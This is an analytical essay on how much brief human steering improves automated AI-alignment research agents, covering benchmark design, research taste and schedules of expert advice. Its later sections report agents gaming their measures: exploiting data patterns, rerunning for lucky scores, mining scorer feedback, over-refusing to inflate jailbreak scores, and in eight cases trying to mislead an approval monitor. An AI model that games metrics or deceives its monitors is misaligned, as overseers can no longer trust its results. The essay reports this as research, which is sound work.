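The two-fault explanation also gives a rough prediction that can be checked against the table. Suppose a paper has to pass independent tests of feasibility and faithfulness, and each half of the advice helps with only one of them. Each half raised the acceptance rate from 0.2 to 0.3, a factor of 1.5, so both together should raise it to 0.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.45. That would be four or five accepted papers, and the experiment produced seven. At a true rate of 0.45, seven or more would occur about one time in ten, so the result is compatible with both the simple explanation and a stronger interaction between early and late advice.

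### How much could be luck?

With only ten topics, chance could explain quite a lot of the difference between schedules. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.07 for seven acceptances against two. Pairing the runs by topic, which is possible because every schedule used the same topics, lowers *p* to 0.06 at best. The comparison between six targeted stages and every stage, seven acceptances against five, gives a *p* of about 0.65.

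Some schedules are identical up to a certain stage, which gives another check. Late-only runs received no advice before stage 14, so until then they were the same as no-input runs. Of the 13 invalid runs in the experiment, 11 failed at stage 17, where the software does not draft a paper if the earlier stages have produced no usable measurements. Yet the no-input schedule produced eight valid papers and the late-only schedule six. Liu and colleagues attribute the low late-only count to the fact that late advice can't create missing evidence. That is true, but it doesn't explain why late-only runs did worse than runs with no advice. The three-checkpoint runs had less advice before stage 17 than the early-only runs, yet produced ten valid papers compared with eight. Unless some of the advice did harm, a difference of two papers in ten seems to be within the range of chance.

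The scores support the six-stage schedule more strongly than the acceptance counts do. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the system without input three times on each of the ten topics and kept the best paper for each, which raised the mean score from 4.03 to 5.62. They caution against comparing this with the single-run results, because picking the best of three noisy scores inflates the average, but the size of the increase gives a rough idea of the noise. The best of three draws from a bell curve averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a rise of 1.6 points suggests a standard deviation of about 1.9. Two schedules with eight papers each would then often differ by a point by chance. The six-stage schedule's lead over no input is 3.2 points, more than three times that. Its lead over every-stage input is a little over twice that, and the gain from early advice alone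 is a quarter of a point, well within what chance could produce.

Rerunning is also an alternative to steering. The best of three unassisted runs had a higher mean than every schedule except the six-stage one, although only three of the ten papers reached the acceptance mark. A run costs $3 to $15 in model fees, so two extra runs cost as much as roughly two to twelve minutes of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Rerunning only works if the score used to pick the best run can be trusted.

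### Scripts and automatic scores

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used scripts rather than live participants. Scripts keep the advice constant, but they also remove most of the risk of human input. In the formula for the value of an intervention, *f* and *c* are both close to zero, because a script never hastily overrules a good decision and requires no attention during the run. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what six short inputs can do than to a forecast for a busy expert. Unlike a live expert, though, a script can't respond to unexpected results.

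Scripting also makes it hard to explain why every-stage input did poorly. Scripted inputs rule out approval fatigue, and most of the additional inputs were plain approvals, which leaves little room for mistaken overturnings. The every-stage schedule covers all six targeted stages. If it delivered the same advice there, its runs had everything the six-stage runs had plus 17 other inputs, yet scored two points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise without information. That may be so, but the effect would be surprisingly large for a message that only tells the system to continue. Chance or an unreported difference between the schedules could also explain the lower score.

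Liu and colleagues report 19 interventions for the six-stage schedule and 29 for the every-stage schedule in their text, but 6 and 23 in their results table. The six-stage schedule also allowed extra pauses when the system's estimated uncertainty was high. These pauses might explain the higher figure for that schedule, but they would also mean that its advantage doesn't come from the six fixed stages alone. An appendix mentions reinforcement learning and finance as topics, but the published topic list includes neither. Every listed topic is small enough to run in under ten minutes on a single processor core, so a mistake wastes very little computing.

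Automatic scoring is a further weakness, because automatic reviewers tend to be generous to papers written by AI. In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) found that automatic reviewers gave such papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. *MLReplicate* (2026), which compared six research systems, also found human reviewers markedly more critical than automated ones. This would not distort a comparison between schedules if the scorer were equally generous to all papers, but advice may steer the system towards what the scorer rewards, for example by telling it to claim nothing beyond the logs. In the cross-validation case, the score came from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality check, which is also one of the stages that receive advice. If Liu and colleagues scored all the papers this way, four of the schedules put expert advice into the stage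 that issued the score. Those four all averaged above 5, while no input and early-only, which had no advice at stage 20, averaged 4.03 and 4.28.

A second comparison in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Separate AI judges used a detailed rubric to grade the code, its execution and the analysis of results on 25 topics, for runs with and without the six-stage advice. The overall score rose from 0.596 to 0.648 out of 1 with the advice, a gain of 9%. The paper scores rose by 80%, but they use a different scale, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. About four-fifths of the 9% gain came from the analysis of results, which counted double, while the score for execution barely moved (0.562 to 0.578). The advice seems to have improved the conclusions drawn from the experiments more than the experiments themselves.

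### Experiments with live researchers

Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall et al., January 2025) is an early example of the same idea with real people. A researcher supplied a research idea, and agents reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote a report. In the assisted mode, the researcher checked the work after every subtask and either let the system continue or had it repeat the subtask with notes. Outside reviewers gave the assisted papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for papers the system wrote alone. The average accepted paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, scored 5.85.

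Ratings rose for technical quality (by 0.75 on a four-point scale) and soundness (by 0.48), but hardly changed for significance and contribution. A person had chosen the idea in both modes, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of that choice, which could still make an agent's research more important. The researchers rated the quality of the experiments in the assisted papers lower than other reviewers had rated those in the unassisted papers, and they blamed the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out exactly what they had in mind.

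Because people intervened after every subtask, nobody can tell which of their inputs helped. The models were also far weaker than today's, so the modest gain is mainly of historical interest. Still, the input came from human reviewers, and Liu and colleagues' experiment also found a modest gain from input at every stage.

A later study, *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds little because it compared only one paper written autonomously with one written under continuous human feedback, on different topics and with an AI judge. The two papers tied at 7.0 according to the text, but the table lists 6.5 against 7.0. A third run stalled before producing any measurements and scored 3.0, which led Ye, Liu and colleagues to conclude that steering mainly improves the weakest runs. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not show that a person rescued the stalled run.

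### Was it the advice or the timing?

Liu and colleagues tied each piece of advice to one stage, with advice on feasibility always given early and advice on claims always given late, so a schedule that skipped a stage also left out that stage's advice. Early-only runs may have done badly because they lacked the advice to match claims to the logs, which an expert could have given on the first day.

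The scripts were written before the runs began, so the experimenters could have given the agent all six pieces of advice at the start. If that had worked equally well, an expert could write a page of instructions and leave. It might have worked less well, because an agent can lose track of an early instruction over a long run, and a reminder at stage 17 comes just before the agent writes its claims. Without that control, the experiment supports giving both kinds of advice but doesn't show whether the expert has to come back to give the second.

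Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, did separate content from timing, on office, tool-use and programming tasks instead of research. They removed a necessary detail from each of 84 task descriptions, then supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, in more than 6,000 runs. They expected the value of the detail to fall as the agent commits itself to work that depends on it. If *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing detail, the value of supplying it then is at most

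$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

An unclear goal affects almost every action from the start, so *C* rises quickly, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

On short tool-use tasks, agents benefited much more from learning the missing goal early. Agents that never learned it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% when they learned it 10% of the way through, but only to 50% when they learned it at the 30% mark, so about three-quarters of the benefit was lost. Learning it at the 70% mark gave no benefit. On programming tasks, the benefit declined much more gradually. The success rate was 46% without the goal, 86% when agents learned it early and 71% when they learned it at the 90% mark. Some of these tasks needed only one action, so timing could not affect them. On the office tasks, agents did so badly under all conditions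 that timing made no clear difference.

Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does more harm than none. Late information left agents clearly worse off in only one case, when they received a missing data source 90% of the way through the tool-use tasks and success fell from 33% to 25%. In the programming tasks, late information about goals, inputs or constraints was always better than none. The experiment is good evidence for settling the goal early, but it gives little reason to withhold a correction because it is late.

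These details were always true, but an expert's advice on a research plan may be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with live users of an everyday AI assistant, found that involving people in planning could make a good initial plan worse. After controlling for plan quality, the researchers found that involvement during execution gave the most accurate results on most tasks. Early advice affects more of the later work, whether the advice is good or bad. A script that only improves the design can't show the harm from bad early advice.

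Experiments on research agents could separate the effect of advice from the effect of its timing by forking runs. The experimenter would copy a run at a chosen moment, then continue one copy with the human input and the other without it. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that write fast code for graphics chips. It argues that comparing whole runs is unreliable because an early change alters everything after it, so the experimenters freeze the program at a given point and vary only the feedback the agent receives. If Liu and colleagues' pipeline were forked at stage 14, both copies would have the same experiment and measurements, so any difference between the resulting papers would come from the late advice or from chance in the last ten stages.

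## Do people still choose better research problems?

Liu and colleagues gave their agents a topic before the first of the 23 stages. People also set the task in the other experiments described so far, so none of these experiments measures how much the choice of problem matters. The argument for spending expert time on this choice is that someone makes it once and every later stage depends on it, so a worthless problem can waste the whole project.

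Even with that much at stake, experts should choose the problem only if they have better research taste than the agent, meaning they are better at predicting which problems and ideas are worth pursuing.

### How TASTE works

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced the first benchmark of this skill in AI safety. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of short research proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced safety researcher preferred.

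Baig and colleagues started with 93 project ideas that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each idea to questions that might have prompted it, such as why defences that score well on benchmarks fail against new attacks in real use. The team added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, leaving 45. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and automatic graders cut these to 20 per question. An agent then picked three of the 20, aiming for variety and for resemblance to the human-written ideas. One of the resulting 135 proposals would test whether a model that has seen records of its own past work under a monitoring system can attack that system better than a model that has only read the specification.

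Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each first worked alone, with about 18 minutes for a question and its three proposals. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed the question with a partner for about 12 minutes and revised their scores. Of the 1,071 overall scores, 49% were a 1 or a 2, and only 14% were a 4 or a 5.

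To limit the benchmark to clear preferences, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which the same researcher had rated both proposals with strong confidence after discussion, with scores at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in the other 18.

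To estimate human performance, the team compared each preference with the scores of other researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with the person who stated the preference. The preferences matched the scores on 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. This estimate would have been between 70% and 82% if the cap had removed different pairs. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

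### How the models scored

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The table shows six of them. The models judged every pair twice, once with the original questions shown and once without, and the overall score combines the two.

| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
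| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | – | 82% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 65% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 61% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 43% | 22% | 56% |

With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about ten points either side of each score. Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the order of the models below it means little. The gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% is harder to attribute to luck. However, four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so the pairs are not fully independent. On the other 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few pairs.

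The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues read the models' written justifications and found that the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. There are only 18 such pairs, but they resemble a common situation in which a researcher has a question, asks an agent for options and must choose one. Fable 5's 69% comes from the conditions that suited it best.

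The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, so the scores may already understate what current models can do.

### Agreeing with experts and being right

TASTE scores a model on its agreement with a researcher. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, and predicting which idea will work once an agent tries it is a separate skill. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three supplied 79. If alignment researchers share a mistaken belief about which problems matter, a model scores higher by copying it than by avoiding it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of consistent human error on fuzzy tasks.

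Random human error also affects the scores, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 77% then means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgement would also score about 87%, because it would disagree with every mistaken label. Fable 5's score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. If the researchers share biases, their real accuracy is lower than 87%.

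### How much is a quick opinion worth?

The 92 pairs are the ones where a researcher felt sure. When Baig and colleagues compared all the preferences that researchers formed alone, two people agreed only 53% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. By the same formula, each would be right about 62% of the time. An opinion formed in 18 minutes may therefore carry a little information, but the data are also compatible with it carrying none.

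Agreement was 68% for views that researchers held strongly after discussion, compared with 59% for strongly held views before discussion and 53% for all views before discussion. For less confident views, agreement fell after discussion, from 56% to 46% for weakly held views and from 49% to 42% for those held with medium confidence. Some of this is noise, but discussion may have helped researchers work out which of their opinions deserved confidence. Strong views after discussion made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons, and they probably concerned the easier ones.

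A second opinion without a conversation did not help. Averaging two partners' separate scores produced 57% agreement. The recorded discussions suggest why. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 disagreements, and about a third came from a researcher misreading the proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier work. A partner can often clear these up in a minute. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. An experiment could settle the factual disagreements, but not those about weighting.

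These figures give a rough estimate of when expert choice is worth the cost. Suppose an agent picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time and an expert 77%, and the worse proposal would waste all the money spent on it. On one of Chen and colleagues' runs, which cost about $960 in model fees, the expert's 17-point advantage would be worth about $163. Having two researchers rate and discuss a question takes one hour of their combined time, or $150 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid, so it would barely break even. For a four-month fellowship with a computing budget of at least $60,000, the same advantage would be worth about $10,200.

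Both estimates favor the expert because they count agreement as accuracy and use an advantage measured only on clear-cut pairs. Even so, the value of choosing well depends heavily on how much work will follow. For a single small run, an expert with a few minutes and no strong view should probably keep the agent's choice.

### Will research taste remain a bottleneck?

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that people will keep the advantage for some time. He thinks AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the main bottleneck is now formalisation and strategic judgement. Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question, before anyone turns that question into a score. For example, a researcher might define deceptive alignment (outwardly good behaviour that conceals other aims) tightly enough that a test would measure the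 right thing. A model can suggest twenty definitions, but someone still has to judge which one captures the worry. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast, with no larger change within 18 months.

His best argument is that as execution gets cheaper, each good choice of direction steers more work, so choosing well becomes more valuable. His evidence that people will keep choosing better than AI is weaker. He notes that three of the five research agendas he considered had not found the right precise questions, but he calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin. For strategic judgement, his main evidence is that nobody claims to have automated it.

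Anthropic's data on its own research fit Africa's description of what people still do. In September 2026, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of this work Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company took about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

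People therefore still gave the high-level instruction, even where Claude led. The figure covers AI research in general, though, and safety work used only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says people still have an advantage in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Staff also had far more new ideas than they could pursue. That makes choosing more important, but it doesn't show that people choose better. Nor does the fact that people still make these decisions, since a company might keep them in human hands out of caution or habit.

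Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the weak-to-strong study, is more optimistic about automation. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he suggests training models on examples of good research taste. He says agents could instead try many things, including some a person with taste would skip, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time.

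Choosing research directions can become the bottleneck even if it takes little time now. Suppose it takes 5% of a project's time and agents do the rest almost instantly. The project can then go at most 20 times as fast, and people spend nearly all the remaining time choosing directions. Leike could therefore be right about how little time taste takes today even if Africa is right about how much it will limit progress. If both are right, choosing directions is a good use of brief human steering, because a few human hours would direct a great deal of agent work.

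The weak-to-strong study is also the best example of search making up for a lack of taste, but people had chosen the problem, and the agents could use the PGR to see which methods worked. Without such a score, filtering ideas takes some of the judgement that the agents lack. Automatic filtering had already cut TASTE's proposals from 80 per question to three, and about half the ratings were still a 1 or a 2. In an earlier blind trial, Baig and colleagues picked the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship. One came last and the other 37th of 74, although nobody noticed that a model had written them.

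Leike suggests filtering findings, which should be easier than filtering proposals because the experiments have already been run. A commenter on his post replied that human science corrects itself partly because independent researchers make different mistakes. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and a filter built on that model may then miss it.

There is some indirect evidence on whether taste can be trained. Leike reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and guesses that the tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Fable 5 is a partial counterexample, because its TASTE score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. Models also seem to have useful knowledge that they don't apply. When Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was newer, the answers correlated moderately with the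 researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own choices. The models mostly preferred whichever proposal they considered more important, and their views on importance barely matched the researchers' preferences, though training might correct that.

Showing models examples of the researchers' ratings had mixed effects. It raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66%, the highest overall score in the study, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on such data could teach a model one person's habits instead of good judgement.

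Models have improved faster on a test of smaller decisions. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win most comparisons only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's moves were weak.

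TASTE scores show no comparable rise. Opus 4.5 scored 54%, and Opus 5, released eight months later, scored 51%. One possible reason is that feedback on the choice of research problem is slow. Developers can tell within hours whether a step in a debugging session was useful, so they can collect many outcomes to train on, but it may take months or years to learn whether a research problem was a good choice.

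## Who should define what counts as success?

Once someone has chosen a problem, the agent needs a measure of whether a method works. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting (doing well on the test without solving the problem behind it). In another version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are optimistic about near-term automation only for failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

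This is a reason to spend expert time on measures only if bad measures are harmful and experts design better ones than agents do. Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers provide plenty of evidence about the harm, but agents didn't design the measure in either study. A team at Meta let agents design the measure and varied how much direction people gave.

### Four levels of human direction

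Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, describe a system called AutoBenchmark, in which an agent builds a benchmark for testing other research agents. The agent runs on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, and works in rounds:

1. The agent writes down which ability it wants to measure, compares at least three designs, and turns one into ten tasks with source material, grading criteria and a reference solution.
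2. The system runs the reference solution. If it scores below 0.9 out of 1, the agent has to repair the tasks.
3. Two solvers attempt every task. One is Muse Spark again, and the other is a smaller model, Muse Glimmer.
4. Five AI judges, also running on Muse Spark, check whether the benchmark measures what it claims to, is correct, can be solved, is useful, and is sound overall.
5. The next round starts from the accepted version on which Muse Spark scored lowest.

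After ten rounds, the system selects the hardest version that passed all five judges. Li and colleagues want hard benchmarks because a test that models already pass can't show whether they are improving. The judges guard against impossible tasks, which are the easiest way to get low scores. Two other models also attempted the tasks, Nvidia's Nemotron after every round and Claude Opus 5 only on the final version. The agent did not see their results.

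At the lowest level of direction, the agent chose everything, including the scientific field. At the second, a person wrote one sentence on what to measure. At the third, a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the agent's sources. At the highest, the person also looked at results during the run and told the agent what to do next.

The clearest results come from Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the criticism. Scores are out of 100, and a lower score means a harder test.

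| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The single sentence had little effect on the three smaller solvers' scores, while the detailed specification roughly halved Muse Spark's and Nemotron's. Opus 5 did better than the other models on the hardest version, which suggests the task isn't broken, because strong and weak models alike should fail a broken task.

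The gain was smaller on Graveyard Bench, which tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that earlier studies have refuted. Moving from one sentence to a detailed specification lowered Nemotron's score from 75.4 to 52, but Opus 5's only from 90.7 to 84.4. By Li and colleagues' standard, the benchmark was still nearly saturated for the strongest model they tried.

These comparisons are limited because Li and colleagues used a single undirected run as the baseline for both benchmarks. The agent also chose its own topic in that run, so the comparison mixes the effect of human direction with the effect of a different topic. Comparing one sentence with a detailed specification is fairer because a person set the topic in both cases.

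Each benchmark also has only ten tasks, and each model attempted each task once per round. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two ten-task averages has a standard error of about 13. Nemotron's 42-point drop on Rebuttal Bench is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be noise from the tasks. Opus 5's 17-point drop could be noise, and its 6-point drop on Graveyard Bench is almost no evidence of a real change. Muse Spark's drop is probably a little exaggerated, because the system chose the version on which Muse Spark did worst.

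The hardest weakness to work around is that the agent received the detailed specification and the chosen sources together. Nobody gave it the sources with only a one-sentence brief, or the specification without the sources. If most of the benefit came from the sources, an expert could send a reading list instead of writing a specification.

### Three instructions in the middle of a run

SilentTrain Bench asks agents to repair bugs that let a model's training run finish without an error message but make the result worse. The agent had a detailed specification and chosen sources from the start, yet after five rounds Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then forked the run at round six and gave one copy three instructions from a person:

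- give the solver a job that takes several hours;
- build each task from the complete source files instead of shortened stand-ins;
- grade a repair by testing how the repaired program behaves, instead of using a fixed checker.

Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from the guided copy and 88.1 on the best version from the unaided one. The scores were 54.2 and 85.6 for Muse Glimmer, and 48.8 and 83.8 for Nemotron. Nemotron, the solver whose results the agent never saw, had the widest gap, at 35 points.

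This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because both copies had the same subject, sources and first five rounds, but it is still a single fork with ten tasks. The first instruction more or less asks for harder tasks, so scores dropped partly because the agent followed that instruction. A standard reminder to make the tasks longer and more realistic might have had much of the same effect without an expert, but Li and colleagues did not try one.

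The fork also complicates the case for detailed specifications. When the agent had a specification and a list of sources but not the three human instructions, it produced a benchmark about as easy as the one it had designed alone (Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the former and 90 on the latter). The agent may have known what was wrong but not how to fix it, since in one round an AI judge pointed out that two of the tasks were textbook bugs the solvers had probably memorised. All three human instructions were about how to build the test, and none changed what it was supposed to measure.

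### Is a detailed specification still sparse?

Li and colleagues do not report how long the specifications took to write. The sources for SilentTrain Bench included a published collection of silent errors and the change histories of 22 code repositories. Someone who works on training software every day might list these sources in an hour, but someone new to the field could need several days to find them and check that they were suitable.

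If the whole specification took one eight-hour day, the run would have to last at least 240 agent-hours to stay within two human minutes per agent-hour, the upper limit used so far for sparse steering. Ten rounds of ten tasks with two solvers make 200 attempts, so the run would reach 240 agent-hours if attempts averaged 72 minutes and the solvers' time counts as agent time. A day of work could therefore be sparse relative to the run, but it isn't brief. The only initial input that certainly took just a minute or two was the single sentence, and it barely helped.

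The three mid-run instructions are a better example of brief steering, though the person first had to work out what was wrong. AutoBenchmark helps by pausing and preparing a summary with the score on each task, the criteria the solvers missed, and links to the full logs. The summary might take ten minutes to read, while the logs could take most of a day.

A good measure can also be reused. Chen and colleagues used the same benchmarks for many separate runs. With that kind of reuse, a day's work on a measure takes much less human time per run than a day's advice on one project.

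### What a poor measure costs

AutoBenchmark mostly tested whether agents could make a benchmark hard. In alignment research, a higher score also has to mean that the model behaves better, and the Anthropic studies contain several cases where a higher score did not reflect better behavior.

Wen and colleagues prepared three datasets, covering chat preferences, mathematics and code, and worked hard to make them difficult to exploit. For the code questions, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess from difficulty alone. The agents still found other regularities in the mathematics and code data that revealed many of the answers without using the weak teacher or the strong model's own knowledge. They also exploited the scoring system by selecting runs that scored well by chance and extracting information from its feedback.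 None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched some, the agents found new ones. Limiting how often agents could request a score helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten requests in several hundred hours.

These expert researchers expected cheating and designed against it, so their failure counts against the idea that an expert can settle the measure of success in one sitting. They eventually ran the main search only on the chat data, which had been the hardest to exploit, and reserved mathematics and code for checking whether the methods transferred.

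Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on the other datasets, mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code. They also tested a method that had recovered 78% of the performance gap in the small-model experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences badly, having tried only one simple way. The method may still work at that scale, but its high score on small models was a poor guide to whether it would.

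Wen and colleagues usually guarded against overfitting with a second set of test questions that were harder or came from another source. In mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on this second set, because the questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Someone has to choose those datasets, which takes some judgement about which flaws they might share with the old ones.

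Chen and colleagues scored agents on several benchmarks at once to guard against overfitting, then tested what happened without that protection. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and could see its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the distance on one and −11.9% on the other, meaning that the second score got worse.

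A larger version of the test used jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different public benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the distance on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on the scores it had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. Anyone who had chosen just one of these well-known benchmarks would have seen steady progress throughout the run, but almost none of it would have carried over to the other scores.

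A model can also do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. Chen and colleagues expected this and disqualified methods that made a model refuse too much. The disqualified methods closed 80.1% of the distance on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In a separate week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, 69 of 73 rejected versions failed the refusal check. The highest-scoring of them got 48.0, and the best accepted version got 21.6. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a much less helpful model as their best result. Building a reliable check takes work, but a person can ask for one in a single sentence, such as "make sure it still answers ordinary questions", and few other comments could change the outcome of a week's search so much.

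Even this measure missed some damage. Another check disqualified methods that clearly lowered general ability, but it had too few test questions to detect a drop in instruction-following smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

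Chen and colleagues also compared scores on the measure with an open-ended audit, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and rates what happens. For deception, the untrained model had an audit rating of 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the rating by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The audit covered only four methods for each failure, too few to show whether the benefit levels off. If it does, the later part of a search mostly raises the score, and the same money might do more good spent on a better measure.

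### Cheating is only part of the problem

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the agents' full logs, including their reasoning. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for attempted cheating. In 26 cases the agent reran the same model hoping for a lucky score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, ranked among the top three methods for its failure, and none became a winning method.

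The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitor noticed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. But cheating wasn't why the single-benchmark methods were useless elsewhere. Catching cheats doesn't remove the need for a good measure, because an agent can follow every rule and still find something that works only on the test it has.

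The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, reports a similar problem. The metrics that agents optimised often did not match the spirit of the task, and independent reruns converged on the same strategies and failures. Comparing reruns may therefore fail to expose a bad measure, because every run goes wrong in the same way, but a person who notices the fault once can correct it for all later runs.

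### Fifty items before the run starts

Each candidate benchmark in the August study had to meet four criteria. The study's cheapest human input was the manual check of about 25 test examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. At a minute per item, this would take 50 minutes and cost $125 in researcher time. Checking four to six benchmarks would cost $500 to $750, less than the $960 in model fees for one full-length run.

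A sample of 25 is enough to find common faults. If a share *s* of the test examples has a visible fault, the chance that 25 random examples include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-s)^{25}$$

Reading 25 randomly chosen examples gives a 93% chance of seeing at least one faulty example if one in ten is faulty, but only a 40% chance if one in fifty is. The reader also has to recognise the fault, so the chance of catching one is lower. Reading the model's responses can also reveal a grader that marks good answers wrong or credits evasive ones.

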